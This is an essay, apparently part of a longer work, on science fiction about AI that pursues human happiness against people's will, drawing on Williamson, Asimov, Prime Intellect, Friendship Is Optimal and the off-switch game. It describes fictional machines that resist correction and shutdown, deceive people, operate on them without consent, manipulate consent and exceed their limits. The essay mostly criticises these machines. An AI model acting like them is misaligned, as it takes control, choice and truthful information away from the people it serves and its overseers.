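Aurora's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. A war fought with weapons based on his physics had killed almost everyone on Wing IV, and he set out to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and military adventurers wanted robots without such limits so they could loot other planets, so Sledge fled to an empty island. There he designed the central brain to defend its Directive against any human interference, which he thought at the time was its best feature.

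Sledge had assumed that nearly everyone would be grateful for the humanoids. He found out what he had done when a man came to kill him. The humanoids overpowered the attacker, then told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis to make them happy under the Directive. They operated on this man too. When Sledge next saw him, he was grinning in a hospital bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids because they existed to make men happy.

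The humanoids have turned "guard men from harm" into enforced contentment. The Directive does not mention happiness, although the humanoids talk about it constantly and Sledge says he meant them to provide it. Williamson never spells out their reasoning, but distress is a form of harm, and the bans cause plenty of it. Miserable people may also kill themselves or attack the central brain, and the humanoids have to prevent both. They could lift some of the bans, but then people would get hurt. An operation removes the misery, leaves every ban in place, and takes away nothing that the Directive tells them to protect.

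Sledge toured the planet and found people sitting idle in splendid houses. The humanoids had forbidden science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept anything lethal out of reach. He calls the futility of this life worse than "war and crime and want and death", a surprising judgment from a man whose discovery had nearly emptied the planet. The humanoids ended war and poverty on Wing IV, and plenty of survivors might have accepted their rule in return, but the humanoids didn't give them the choice and operated on those who complained.

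When Sledge tried to rewrite the Directive so that people could take risks "and take the consequences", the humanoids stopped him. He had prepared for this by building in an exemption that barred them from touching him or interfering with his freedom unless he asked. The humanoids ignored it because it ranked below the Directive, and they sent him into exile.

Fifty years later, in the apartment above Underhill's garage, the two men build a weapon to destroy the central brain. The humanoids have known about the weapon all along, and let Sledge finish it because they want its power source. He collapses. His exemption forbids them to help or hinder him, so they stand and watch until he gives up the exemption. A humanoid asks whether he wishes to accept their total service, and he whispers, "I do." His consent isn't free, because he believes he is dying and has no other way to get treatment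 from them.

The next day Sledge has a bandage on the back of his head and no idea that he ever invented anything. A humanoid says it has removed a tumour that was giving him hallucinations. Underhill realises that the machines have learned to lie to keep people content. On the drive home his humanoid asks whether he is happy. He is terrified, but he says that everything is wonderful and that it won't have to operate on him. Once unhappy people face surgery, even a machine that sincerely wanted to know whether they welcomed its care could not find out by asking them.

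Williamson explained where the story came from in McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people fear that well-intentioned inventions could end in disaster. Only much later did he trace its emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where adults shielded him from every danger. He felt trapped by people he loved and so could not hate. His childhood fits the story better than the bomb does. Most of us accept that parents may overrule a small child, partly because the child will grow up and take over, but people under the humanoids never get to take over.

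### *The Humanoids*

Williamson's 1949 novel brings the same robots to another planet and renames their inventor Warren Mansfield. The hero, Clay Forester, is a physicist who runs a secret weapons project. The humanoids shut it down and give his unhappy wife a drug called euphoride. Yudkowsky used the same name for the drug in his reply to Hibbard. Forester joins a small resistance whose members have psychic powers, but they lose. The humanoids and their human allies have developed a device that controls minds directly, and they use it on him. He wakes up healthy and grateful, with mental powers of his own.

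Some readers take this as a happy ending. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the 1996 edition, finds the novel more hopeful than the story. The plot supports this reading. The humanoids arrive when Forester's world is close to a catastrophic war, and Mansfield, who created them, now approves of them. Frank Ironsmith, a young mathematician, gets on well with the humanoids, and they leave him and his friends largely unsupervised, so their rule doesn't have to take away everyone's freedom.

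The argument that Forester was converted by force is simpler, since he approves of the humanoids only after the device has worked on his mind. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) leaves open whether Williamson meant this approval seriously or as grim irony, like the end of George Orwell's *1984*. He also notes that an opponent of the humanoids in the novel defends "the worth and the dignity and the rights of each individual".

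Forester's gratitude doesn't show that the humanoids deserve it, because the device would have made him grateful either way. Ironsmith's approval is better evidence, since his mind is intact. But the humanoids exempt him from most of what other people have to put up with, which makes it easier for him to approve of them.

### Calvin's defence of the Machines

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) makes the opposite case. It is set in 2052, when computers called the Machines plan the economy in each of the world's four regions. According to a March 2026 retelling in Deseret News, the Machines have eliminated shortages, waste, famine and unemployment. Lately they have been making small mistakes, and Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to help him find out why.

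Stoddard explains that each mistake takes money and influence away from executives connected with the Society for Humanity, which wants people to make economic decisions for themselves. Byerley suspects these men of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. Calvin answers that a Machine would notice an executive's tendency to disobey and adjust its next instruction, so the Machines must be making the mistakes deliberately. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law, but they now apply it to humanity as a whole. Humanity depends on them, so they must protect themselves, and they do so as gently as they can. For example, an executive might lose his post and find a slightly lesser one.

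The Machines keep all this secret. Calvin thinks they must, because knowing would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. Asimov had given a robot the same motive in "Liar!" (1941). Here too, a rule against harm has become a rule against unhappiness, though the Machines don't perform surgery.

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided what happened to people. On her account, the Machines have replaced these accidental forces, and it would be wrong to compare them with a self-governing humanity that never existed. Nobody consented to the Great Depression either, and the Machines understand the forces that caused such things and want us to flourish. The only people harmed are a few disappointed executives, who can still work,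 enjoy their leisure and complain. If we object that we might choose a different future, Calvin asks how we would know which future was best, when we lack nearly all the information the Machines have.

This position is much harder to attack than the humanoids', because most of us already live with arrangements we never agreed to and could not explain. Many people would accept it if it ended famine.

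But Calvin's comparison overlooks that people have learned about the economy and the weather, even without controlling them, and have built central banks and flood defences as a result. They cannot learn from the Machines' decisions, because the Machines hide their reasons. Calvin allows that the Machines may be steering towards a farming society, or one with rigid castes, and that nobody would know. If a Machine had a subtly mistaken idea of what is good for people, the world would look the same to her. She can rely only on her confidence in the First Law, which the Machines have just reinterpreted without telling anybody.

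Stoddard reads the two stories as rival views of government in the New Deal era. Liberals of the time saw public agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought the agencies were destroying freedom in the name of public welfare. The comparison suits Williamson, whose humanoids take over private business much as a socialist state would. It fits Asimov less well, because voters can dismiss the government that runs an agency, but nobody in 2052 can dismiss the Machines. At the end of the story, Byerley calls this horrible and Calvin calls it wonderful.

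### *Pluribus*

The television series *Pluribus*, which began on Apple TV in November 2025, deals with the same problem without an AI. A virus built from an alien radio signal joins almost everyone on Earth into one contented mind, and hundreds of millions die in the process. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist in Albuquerque whose partner also dies.

The joined mind is a more considerate carer than the humanoids. It doesn't lie, it won't knowingly hurt anyone, and it gives Carol nearly anything she asks for, including a hand grenade. It also openly tells her that it wants her to join. It needs her stem cells to convert her, but it won't put a needle into her without her permission, which she refuses to give. At the end of the first season she learns that it can get the cells from eggs she froze years earlier, and that it will convert her this way while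 keeping to the letter of her refusal.

Kusimayu, a young Peruvian woman, makes the opposite choice. She misses her family, who have already joined, and willingly converts while they sing to her. Once she has joined, the singing stops and the villagers walk away, leaving behind the young goat she had been cuddling. Her consent is about as genuine as consent could be, but she cannot take it back because she no longer exists as a separate person.

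Vince Gilligan, who created *Pluribus*, has said that he came up with the idea years before ChatGPT and was not thinking of AI, though he doesn't mind if viewers see it there. He has also said that he hates AI, and the credits state that humans made the show.

### Wronging people who end up content

Most people who hear about Sledge's operation think the humanoids wronged him, though he says the next day that he is feeling a lot better. A hedonist has trouble explaining why the operation would have wronged him. Philosophers who write about paternalism offer two main explanations, but only one still holds when the paternalist is a superintelligence.

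John Stuart Mill gave the better-known argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the strongest reason not to interfere in people's private lives was that interference usually goes wrong, because outsiders know less about a person's circumstances than that person does and care less about their welfare. This is a very good argument against busybodies and governments, but it doesn't work against a machine that knows Aurora better than she knows herself and whose only goal is her welfare.

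The other explanation is that people have authority over their own lives, and someone else doesn't gain that authority by knowing better. A doctor usually knows more than her patient about which treatment will work, but she still needs his permission. If she operates without it and he recovers, she has both helped and wronged him. He may forgive her because he is pleased with the result, but that doesn't show she was entitled to operate.

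Sledge and Forester later approve of what was done to them, but their approval is a result of the operation, so it doesn't justify the operation. Later agreement sometimes seems to count. Parents rely on it when they vaccinate a screaming child who will be glad of it at twenty, and the grown child's approval is worth something because the vaccine didn't produce it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a psychological process that could convert two people with opposed religious beliefs to each other's faith. Both resist it, and both would sincerely hold their new beliefs afterwards. Rawls concluded that we still may not put them through it. If later agreement were enough, anyone with a sufficiently effective technique could justify using it on anybody.

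A utilitarian can deny that authority over one's own life matters in itself. On this view, we value consent because it ordinarily protects us from other people's mistakes, and our horror at Sledge's bandage is a good habit that doesn't fit this case. No story can refute this serious answer, since writers choose details that will make us feel the horror. But the utilitarian must then say that the humanoids' main fault was doing the operation late, after years of avoidable misery.

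### Why a certain machine resists correction

As the opening section explained, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. The machines in Williamson's and Asimov's stories are also so certain that they don't treat an objection as evidence about whether they are right.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out why this matters in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A household robot is considering whether to lock its owner's workshop. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this would do her 10 units of good, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do her 10 units of harm. If it locks the door without asking, the expected result is

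$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

If it asks first, and she knows what is good for her, she will agree in the good case and refuse in the bad one, where nothing then happens:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot does better by asking her. It has a reason to leave her free to say no, because it learns something from her refusal.

If the robot is instead certain that the lock would do her good, locking the door is worth 10. Asking is worth at most 10, and only 8 if she wrongly refuses one time in five. The robot can learn nothing from her refusal, so it has a reason to take the decision away from her.

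The humanoids reason in this way throughout. They treat the attempt to kill Sledge as proof that the central brain needs stronger defences. When Underhill says he wanted to stop them because they were choking the life out of mankind, a humanoid tells him that his effort proves he cannot tell good from evil. Asimov's Machines are politer, but they too treat an executive's disobedience as a fact about the executive, which they allow for next time, rather than as a hint that the instruction was bad.

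Building machines that stay unsure about what is good for us would help, but the uncertainty protects people only while it lasts. A machine that had studied Aurora for thirty years might reasonably conclude that it had nothing left to learn from asking her. Letting people correct the machine is also risky, because the worst people could then change it too. Sledge made the Directive unalterable to keep them from doing so, which meant that its first mistake would be permanent. He understandably chose that danger after seeing the other one destroy a planet.

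### Would a wiser machine leave us free?

Defenders of the happiness goal can reply that the humanoids pursued it badly. Freedom is one of the main causes of human happiness, so a wiser machine with the same goal would have let people keep their cars and sewing needles.

A machine whose only goal is happiness will give people freedom only until it finds a better way to make them happy. Suppose Aurora's happiness is 7 out of 10 when she runs her own house and 3 when the humanoids run it for her. The machine will give back her car keys. If it then discovers an operation that would leave her supervised, safe and at 9, it will take the keys away again. Freedom still makes her happier than confinement without the operation, but it was only a means to her happiness, and the machine has found a better one. The humanoids go through much the same stages. They tell Underhill that others protested at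 first, and that the humanoids have since learned how to make everyone happy.

The machine might not need to operate on anyone. If people are happy because they feel free, it can make them feel free while keeping control, as Asimov's Machines more or less do. Some people find choosing a burden and are happier when others decide for them, so the machine would have no reason to leave them free.

A more careful defender can redefine the goal as authentic happiness. The philosopher L. W. Sumner has argued that a person's happiness counts as well-being only if it is authentic, meaning that the person is informed and has reached their values autonomously. Sledge's contentment fails that test, so a machine that aimed at authentic happiness would have left his brain alone. This definition is better, but it works by giving freedom a value that doesn't depend on how people feel, as the second view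 holds. It also still lets the machine sacrifice one person's authentic happiness for other people's. If one man's attack on the central brain threatened the authentic happiness of billions, a machine that adds up authentic happiness would still operate on him.

To stop that, the builders would have to treat a person's refusal as a limit on what the machine may do, rather than as one more quantity to add up. (The computer in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* grants nearly every wish, which is different from respecting refusals and raises different problems.) Sledge's exemption was a limit of this kind, but it failed because he ranked it below the Directive. If he had ranked it higher and extended it to everyone, Underhill could have kept his business and his tools, but the humanoids would also have had to let people drink themselves to death.

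Mill did not want a rule that strict. He thought we may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, Mill would let him go. A machine could follow this rule, but it would have to judge whether a person understands the risk, and the humanoids had already decided that nobody does.

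## Third view: a life of satisfied desires leaves out what matters

If the machine learned to accept refusals, it would find out what each person wanted, provide it, and leave alone anyone who preferred to manage without help. Aurora could have her novels back, and Sledge could have his memory back. Some writers have imagined machines that come fairly close to this and still considered the result a disaster, because people could have everything they wanted and find that they had lost something important. These writers disagree about what is lost.

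### A computer that grants wishes

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, is about a computer scientist called Lawrence who builds machines that can think. They follow three laws that Lawrence has adapted from Asimov, starting with the First Law, and none of the three mentions happiness. In Williams's wording, the other two require a machine to obey human beings unless they tell it to harm another human, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

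Lawrence's greatest machine, Prime Intellect, at first applies the First Law strictly. After a gunman shoots at Lawrence in a television studio, it refuses to appear with him before an audience again, even when he says he will order it to. Then his employers threaten to shut down the project because the military has no use for a computer that won't kill. Prime Intellect looks for something valuable to offer them, studies the physics of its own chips, and discovers that it can move and alter matter at will.

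Lawrence has a few minutes to limit this power, and he spends them trying to write consent into the First Law. Prime Intellect accepts a rule against altering a human being without permission, and another against interpreting the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict their behaviour. It rejects a third rule, against manipulating a person's surroundings without permission, because that conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

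Prime Intellect has found a hospital where Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, is dying of a morphine overdose. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing her painkillers for years, so her chart showed a tolerance she did not have. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, which brings back her pain, and then removes the tumours. Nobody asks her whether she wants any of this. She still needs help that Prime Intellect does not know how to give, so it builds itself more processors to understand her body, and then more again. By the end of this process, which the characters call the Change, it has remade the universe. Everyone is immortal and lives in Cyberspace, where they can have almost anything they ask for.

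Williams reintroduces Caroline six centuries later as a woman who is proud of having once caught rabies. She is one of the Death Jockeys, who die elaborately and painfully for sport and are revived each time by Prime Intellect. Before each death she makes a contract that stops Prime Intellect from rescuing her too early, even if she changes her mind and begs. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders.

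It seems odd that a computer which would not let Lawrence go on television lets Caroline die in agony. The explanation is that death is no longer permanent, so a death on request does much less harm than it used to. Prime Intellect decides such cases by calculating a fraction for each law:

$$\text{action potential} = \frac{\text{harm if it acts}}{\text{harm if it does not act}}.$$

Prime Intellect has to act when the fraction falls below one. If Caroline begs for rescue halfway through a contract, the fraction drops to about 1.06. Her sport depends on that six per cent margin, which keeps Prime Intellect from stepping in.

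### Who counts as human

The three laws protect only human beings, and Lawrence defined "human" in a way that leaves out animals and aliens. At the time of the Change, some four hundred other worlds had life. Prime Intellect stopped all of it and has kept the worlds inactive since, because their inhabitants might one day do to people what it had done to them. Lawrence says the risk is very small but the harm would be very great. He has failed to change its mind, and it no longer lets him alter its definitions.

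The word "human" is also hard to apply inside Cyberspace. Some people have turned themselves into animals, and others have given up bodies altogether. Prime Intellect treats them all as human because they started out in human bodies and still have desires for it to satisfy. Caroline objects, and Lawrence agrees, that this is circular, since Prime Intellect has to serve human beings and then counts whatever it serves as human.

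The hardest case is people who stimulate their own pleasure centres. Prime Intellect may not probe anyone's mind to find out which neurons give pleasure, but a person can order it to stimulate one neuron after another and tell it which ones feel good. Once people have found them all, they do nothing but stimulate them. This is wireheading with complete consent, so Lawrence's rule about permission does not prevent it. AnneMarie ended up in this state after an open-ended death contract involving Caroline. Prime Intellect still counts her as human, but it has doubts. These doubts lowered the fraction for death contracts to 0.99, and Caroline could continue her sport only by adding a time limit.

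Nearly six hundred years after the Change, Caroline reaches the island where Lawrence lives alone, intending to denounce him. She learns that he has almost no control over Prime Intellect, the AI he created, and that it keeps a fraction for reversing the Change. The fraction stood at 37 before AnneMarie's collapse, fell to about 12 afterwards, and is now 4.6. Caroline decides to lower it further by arguing with Prime Intellect, which can hear her. Lawrence's monitor shows the number changing as she talks.

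| Step in the argument | Action potential for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Before she begins | 4.6 |
| Caroline says she has not been human since the Change, because human beings need something to fight, resist or work for | 3.8 |
| It is too late for people like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Stimulation is a black hole that no one leaves, and Prime Intellect must help people into it | 2.8 |
| Everybody will eventually fall in | 1.4 |
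| The Change will therefore cause far more death than it has prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to start finding his own pleasure centres | 0.999 |

At 0.999 Prime Intellect has to reverse the Change, but it lacks the resources. It breaks down, and the island disintegrates around them.

As a piece of reasoning, Caroline's argument rests on two claims. One is that a person who does nothing but enjoy direct stimulation has in effect died. A hedonist would deny this, and so, officially, does Prime Intellect. The other is that everyone will get there in the end. If each person has a fixed chance *p* of giving in each year, and nobody ever comes back, then the share of people still outside after *n* years is

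$$(1-p)^n.$$

For immortals, any fixed risk, however small, eventually becomes a near certainty. If *p* is one in a thousand, about 55 per cent of people are still living ordinary immortal lives after six hundred years, but only about one in 22,000 after ten thousand years.

But the risk need not stay constant. The people most attracted to permanent pleasure would presumably go first, and those who remained would be harder to tempt. If the yearly chance began at one in a thousand and halved every century, about 82 per cent of people would never give in. Caroline gives no reason to think that the risk stays constant, and neither Lawrence nor Prime Intellect asks her for one. Lawrence accepts the argument mainly because he is exhausted. Someone who enjoyed life in Cyberspace could reasonably have wanted the argument checked before Caroline ended that life.

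Two people bring down Cyberspace, a world with more inhabitants than the Earth ever had, without consulting anyone else. Caroline, one of the two, has spent six centuries resenting what Prime Intellect did without asking her, and she then does much the same to everybody else.

### What Caroline says is missing

Caroline and Lawrence wake up on an empty, Earthlike world without any machines, apparently mortal again. They have children. Decades later, at the end of the book, the dying Caroline tells her daughter that Cyberspace was the worst thing ever because "Nothing mattered." She gives her tattoos as an example. She wore many sets over the years in Cyberspace, where a wish could move or remove them, but she cares about the ones she has now because she will die with them.

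This argument is better than the one about black holes. When people can undo a choice without losing anything, the choice doesn't commit them to anything, and much of what people value consists of commitments. A marriage or a career means something partly because it closes off other possibilities. If Prime Intellect can restore all those possibilities the same day, it is hard to say what anyone has given up.

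Williams gives another explanation in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's ideas. He argues that fun and happiness are states, whereas life is a process, and that solving a Rubik's Cube is enjoyable because it changes the person who solves it. As evidence, he describes card counters he knew who found winning their first million dollars an adventure but the second a grind. They had mastered blackjack so completely that they were visibly bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

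The card counters show that people tire of a game they have mastered, but their example is weaker evidence about a universe in which Prime Intellect could supply a harder game every day. Williams replies that people who live forever and keep growing will eventually run out of room to grow. They would then have to shrink sometimes, perhaps by gradually forgetting things, and he expects that people would find any workable version of this unpleasant. He may be right, but that problem would arise only in the very distant future, and Caroline says that Cyberspace bored her from the start.

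Her own behaviour also counts against her argument. To reach Lawrence she has to complete what he calls the Task, a test he designed to keep visitors away. It begins on an ocean world with a lethal sun and a wrecked spaceship, and Prime Intellect will not answer her while she is there. She spends 86 days in the ship, building an outrigger canoe out of metal cylinders, then rows and sails it for 186 days, resting after every fifty thousand strokes. She is so absorbed that when Lawrence greets her by name, she takes a moment to recognise it. This is the kind of struggle she says Cyberspace lacks, yet it takes place there. Other people want it too. Four or five a day have accepted the Task for nearly two hundred years, about 300,000 attempts in all, and only eight people reached the island.

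Williams mostly asserts the loss instead of showing it. Caroline says nothing mattered, but readers see her working single-mindedly for most of a year. Lawrence mentions that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but none of them gets a speech. The book is more convincing about Lawrence, who has sat on an island for centuries watching a number he cannot change. He lacks the power to repair his mistake, so his case belongs with the complaint about freedom.

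The ending is the hardest test of Caroline's opinion. She knows how to make metal, gunpowder and steam engines, but she teaches her descendants none of it, so that they will have to struggle. She also hopes to delay the day when one of them shoots another. She knows that some will die while hunting, because without arrows they have to get close to their prey. Lawrence never approved of the plan. To his credit, Williams has her die unsure whether it was right.

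### Friendship and ponies

Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) has a sillier premise, but its AI is more careful. According to the story's entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to fiction, it opens with the toy company Hasbro commissioning an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoons. Hanna, who runs the studio that makes the game, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. She builds an artificial version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, called Celest-A.I., and gives it a single drive to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

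The instruction is better than most in earlier stories. It doesn't mention smiles or pleasure, and it doesn't commit the machine to anyone's theory of the good life. If a man values difficult mathematics or honest friends who argue with him, Celest-A.I. will provide them. The last four words, "through friendship and ponies", probably looked harmless to Hanna, since they describe what happens in the game. But they are part of the terminal goal, so when Celest-A.I. becomes superintelligent, it still satisfies people's values only in that way.

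It can do this best by running people's minds on its own hardware, so it invites them to emigrate to Equestria, the cartoon's country, by having their brains scanned and destroyed. Each person wakes up as a pony in a private part of Equestria designed to suit them, among other ponies that Celest-A.I. has created to be their good friends. Hanna has forbidden it to upload anyone who does not agree.

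Celest-A.I. keeps this rule, but the rule protects almost nobody. The AI understands human psychology well and thinks far faster than any human. As TV Tropes points out, it is also gaining enough influence over the world to arrange events so that nearly anyone would agree to go, however reluctant they were at first. It does this to a man called Lars. It doesn't need to threaten anybody, because civilisation slowly collapses around those who remain as more people leave. An offer that someone could sensibly have refused in the first year therefore becomes much harder to refuse later.

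When someone accepts an offer, we normally take that as evidence that it is good for them, because people tend to turn down bad offers. But if a salesman could persuade anyone to buy any car, good or bad, his sales would be evidence only of his skill. Celest-A.I. is in much the same position. It may well be right that Lars will be happy as a pony, but his agreement is no evidence of that, because he would have agreed either way. The humanoids ask Sledge for his consent when he is helpless. Celest-A.I. can ask people who are healthy and well informed, but their consent is hardly better evidence that the offer is good for them.

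The story's main horror comes from the definition of "human" that Hanna gave Celest-A.I. When it has finished with the Earth, the AI spreads through space and turns whatever it finds into more computing hardware for Equestria. Some of the planets it reaches have intelligent inhabitants who don't fit the definition, so it disregards their values and uses them as raw material, while the ponies at home remain perfectly content.

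Prime Intellect at least keeps its aliens in storage, and its doubts about them grow as human beings become stranger, whereas Celest-A.I. has no such doubts. Both works show much the same flaw. The instruction refers to human beings, somebody had to define that term, and the machine applied the definition to cases that person did not have in mind.

It is surprisingly hard to say what is missing from the lives of the people inside Equestria, who have friends, challenges and work that suits them. If a pony valued knowing what had happened to the aliens, Celest-A.I. would have some reason to tell her, or else to arrange that she stopped caring. Iceman shows the loss to the aliens through the plot rather than a speech, but the ponies don't bear that loss. Readers who think the ponies themselves have been cheated have to bring that opinion to the story, and a fair number of readers don't. In a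 post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the forum of another science fiction setting, one reader judged that this fictional humanity had been absurdly lucky, given what else could have come of building such a machine, but wanted much tighter rules about consent.

### A private world

In Béchard's *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, a machine is ordered to protect people and never to harm them. It keeps everyone safe by isolating each person in a private world that follows their desires. The order gives the machine no reason to ask for people's agreement. It covers everyone, unlike the definitions in the other two works, which leave some people out.

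The machine expects desires to become stable once it reliably meets them. This is plausible for hunger, but less so for many of the things people want most. People often learn what they want from others who want something different, such as a friend who insists on lending them a book. A world that follows a woman's desires can only work from the ones she already has, so her desires might well become stable, but mostly because nothing new reaches her.

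The companions in these worlds are only reflections. When a man tells one of them about his day, makes her laugh or apologises for something cruel he said, there is nobody to listen, find him funny or forgive him. This loss follows from the arrangement, so Béchard doesn't need a character to announce it, and that makes it more convincing than Caroline's complaint about boredom. A hedonist would say the man is no worse off if he never notices, and would say the same of the widow with her simulated husband. According to an objective list theory that includes friendship, he has lost something very important, however pleasant his evenings are.

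His companions' behaviour would not settle the question. They could disagree with him, keep him waiting and refuse to see him for a week if that kept him interested. But they would do all of this for his sake, whereas a real friend sometimes acts for reasons that have nothing to do with him, such as when she cancels dinner because she has a cold.

### Why one omission can ruin the rest

Caroline misses struggle and an end to life, Béchard's characters lack other people, and the victims in Iceman's story are creatures nobody remembered to include. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) offers a general explanation for why such gaps would be so damaging. He argued that humans value many different things, which do not reduce to a single one such as happiness, and that some of them, though not all, are so important that leaving out just one would destroy most of the worth of the future.

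His best example is boredom. A machine that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience anyone could have and replay it forever.

Some invented numbers show why the rest of the list doesn't help if boredom is missing. Suppose the best possible day is worth 10 to you the first time, and each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. A year of that day is then worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never quite reaches 20. A year of 365 different days, each worth an ordinary 6, is worth 2,190. A machine that leaves out boredom scores the repeated day at 10 every time, for a total of 3,650, so it chooses the repetition. You lose about 99 per cent of what you could have had, even though the machine correctly scores everything that makes that day good, including the friends, the food and the conversation.

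Yudkowsky also compared the problem to dialling a telephone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted.

The comparison exaggerates, because many omissions are survivable. Laws and budgets leave out most of what people care about, but societies get by because nobody pursues a budget to the exclusion of everything else, and people make up for what it omits. An omission becomes ruinous when a machine is powerful enough to push its goal to the limit and can score higher by sacrificing the missing thing. If keeping variety didn't lower its score, even a machine that didn't value variety might leave us with some. So the more thoroughly a machine remakes the world to fit its goal, the more complete that goal has to be.

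Prime Intellect and Celest-A.I. avoid this problem by having no list of human values. Each lets people supply their own, by asking for things or by having their values read. Neither is likely to overlook boredom, because people complain when they are bored. This is an advantage over the smile-maximisers, and it explains why life inside these worlds is so much better than life under the humanoids.

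But someone still has to write down whose values count and what it means to satisfy them. Lawrence and Hanna avoided defining the good life, and whole inhabited worlds were still lost because each of their definitions of "human" left out the inhabitants. Asking people what they want could not have revealed the mistake, because the definition excluded the only ones in a position to object.

### Could the machine supply what is missing?

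A superintelligence could supply whatever critics say a life of satisfied desires leaves out, whether that is struggle, company, danger or an end to life. This objection threatens the whole of the third view because it applies to any missing ingredient a critic names.

It works very well against Caroline's complaint about struggle, as Lawrence's Task shows. She could answer that the Task is not serious, because Prime Intellect can undo any harm that comes from failing it. This is true, but the machine could hide that protection, and Williams suggests in his essay that it may have done so. If Caroline and Lawrence woke up in Cyberspace after the last page, he writes, their whole hard life on the empty world might be Prime Intellect working out how to keep people happy in the long run. The breakdown would then have been part of that effort. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, a note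 about an unfinished sequel, Williams says he planned to begin from this assumption, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple.

On that reading, Caroline got what she asked for. She had tattoos she would die with, children who might not survive, and a life whose outcome she could not know. But she falsely believed that she had escaped and that her choices were final, when Prime Intellect could have restored everyone she lost. Robert Nozick raised the question of whether such a deception matters if the person never finds out. He imagined an experience machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Williams's plot cannot settle that question, and his original complaint, that a life without struggle is empty, no longer counts against the machine.

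To provide hidden struggle, however, Prime Intellect would have to stop granting wishes and start deciding what was good for people, as the humanoids do. In Williams's words, it would have learned that it "cannot rely entirely on what people think they need". It could ask for permission first. Caroline might agree to spend seventy years believing that she was mortal, then wake up and choose again. This seems to be the best arrangement open to a machine of this kind, and many people might accept it. It would not satisfy someone who wants her death to be real, because a machine whose First Law forbids it to let people die can offer her only a convincing imitation.

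The third view finds little to criticise in life inside Equestria in Iceman's story, because Celest-A.I. can already supply struggle, variety and affectionate friends to anyone who values them, and the friends it creates have minds of their own. A man who dislikes ponies has a legitimate grievance, since Celest-A.I.'s instruction prevents it from giving him a life without them. But deleting the last four words of Hanna's instruction, "through friendship and ponies", would remove that grievance. The loss of the alien worlds is much more serious, and Celest-A.I. has no reason to make up for it, because under its definition nothing of value has been lost. That is a strong objection to the machine, but it concerns justice to outsiders and would apply just as well if the ponies' lives were perfect.

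The objection is weakest against Béchard's novel. His machine separates people because they harm one another, so letting them be together would bring back the danger it exists to remove. It could let them meet in a simulation where nobody can be physically hurt, and that would be enough if it counted only physical injuries as harms. But people who really meet can also humiliate and abandon one another, and a machine that counts those as harms would have to keep them apart in the simulation too.

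The machine might instead make artificial companions with minds and wishes of their own, as Celest-A.I. does. But they could fall out of love with the people they were made for, hurting those people, so the machine would have to build them so that they never did. They would then be reflections again. To give people real company, the machine would have to accept that some of them would get hurt, which its instruction doesn't allow.

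## Fourth view: such a world would be good

Many people share the view of the friend who asked Béchard where to sign up. Those who defend a machine-run happy world think a machine could make people far happier than they are now without acts such as forced surgery or turning inhabited planets into computers. They also think the stories unfairly hide this possibility.

### The unhappy witness

A hedonist can first object that these stories show a supposedly happy world through the eyes of someone who is miserable in it. Underhill is terrified of his own robot, and Caroline has been angry for six centuries. Their misery is bad by the hedonist's own standard, so recoiling from it is not a reason to reject hedonism. Williamson ends his story while Underhill is still afraid, before the humanoids operate on him.

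A fairer test would be to tell "With Folded Hands" from the point of view of Underhill's wife a year later, when she is healthy and cheerful and no longer misses her novels. Many readers would still object, even though she isn't suffering. Hedonists usually attribute this objection to habit. Freedom, honesty and friendship have nearly always brought pleasure, so we learn to value them without checking whether they do so in a particular case. Similarly, someone who grew up in a famine may go on hoarding tins in a city full of shops. This explanation is plausible, but such habits would form whether or not friendship also matters for its own sake, so they aren't evidence either way.

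Eduardo Zugasti's novel *The Rumour* attacks the hedonist's world more directly. After an ecological collapse, an AI called Concordia governs a human colony on Mars and regulates the colonists' emotions. It makes sure they get what they want, and shapes their wants to stay within what it can provide. Zugasti meant the book as a criticism of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible.

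A utilitarian friend of his replies that Concordia serves only one version of utilitarianism, the passive fulfilment of preferences. The friend considers satisfaction necessary for a good life but far from sufficient, citing Mill's remark that a dissatisfied Socrates is better off than a satisfied fool. In the friend's view, utilitarians should first end pain and then design an "Olympic existence" for people as lucid and unyielding as Selene Yarrow, a politician in the novel's prequel. The friend would not call a society a utopia if it could not produce someone like her.

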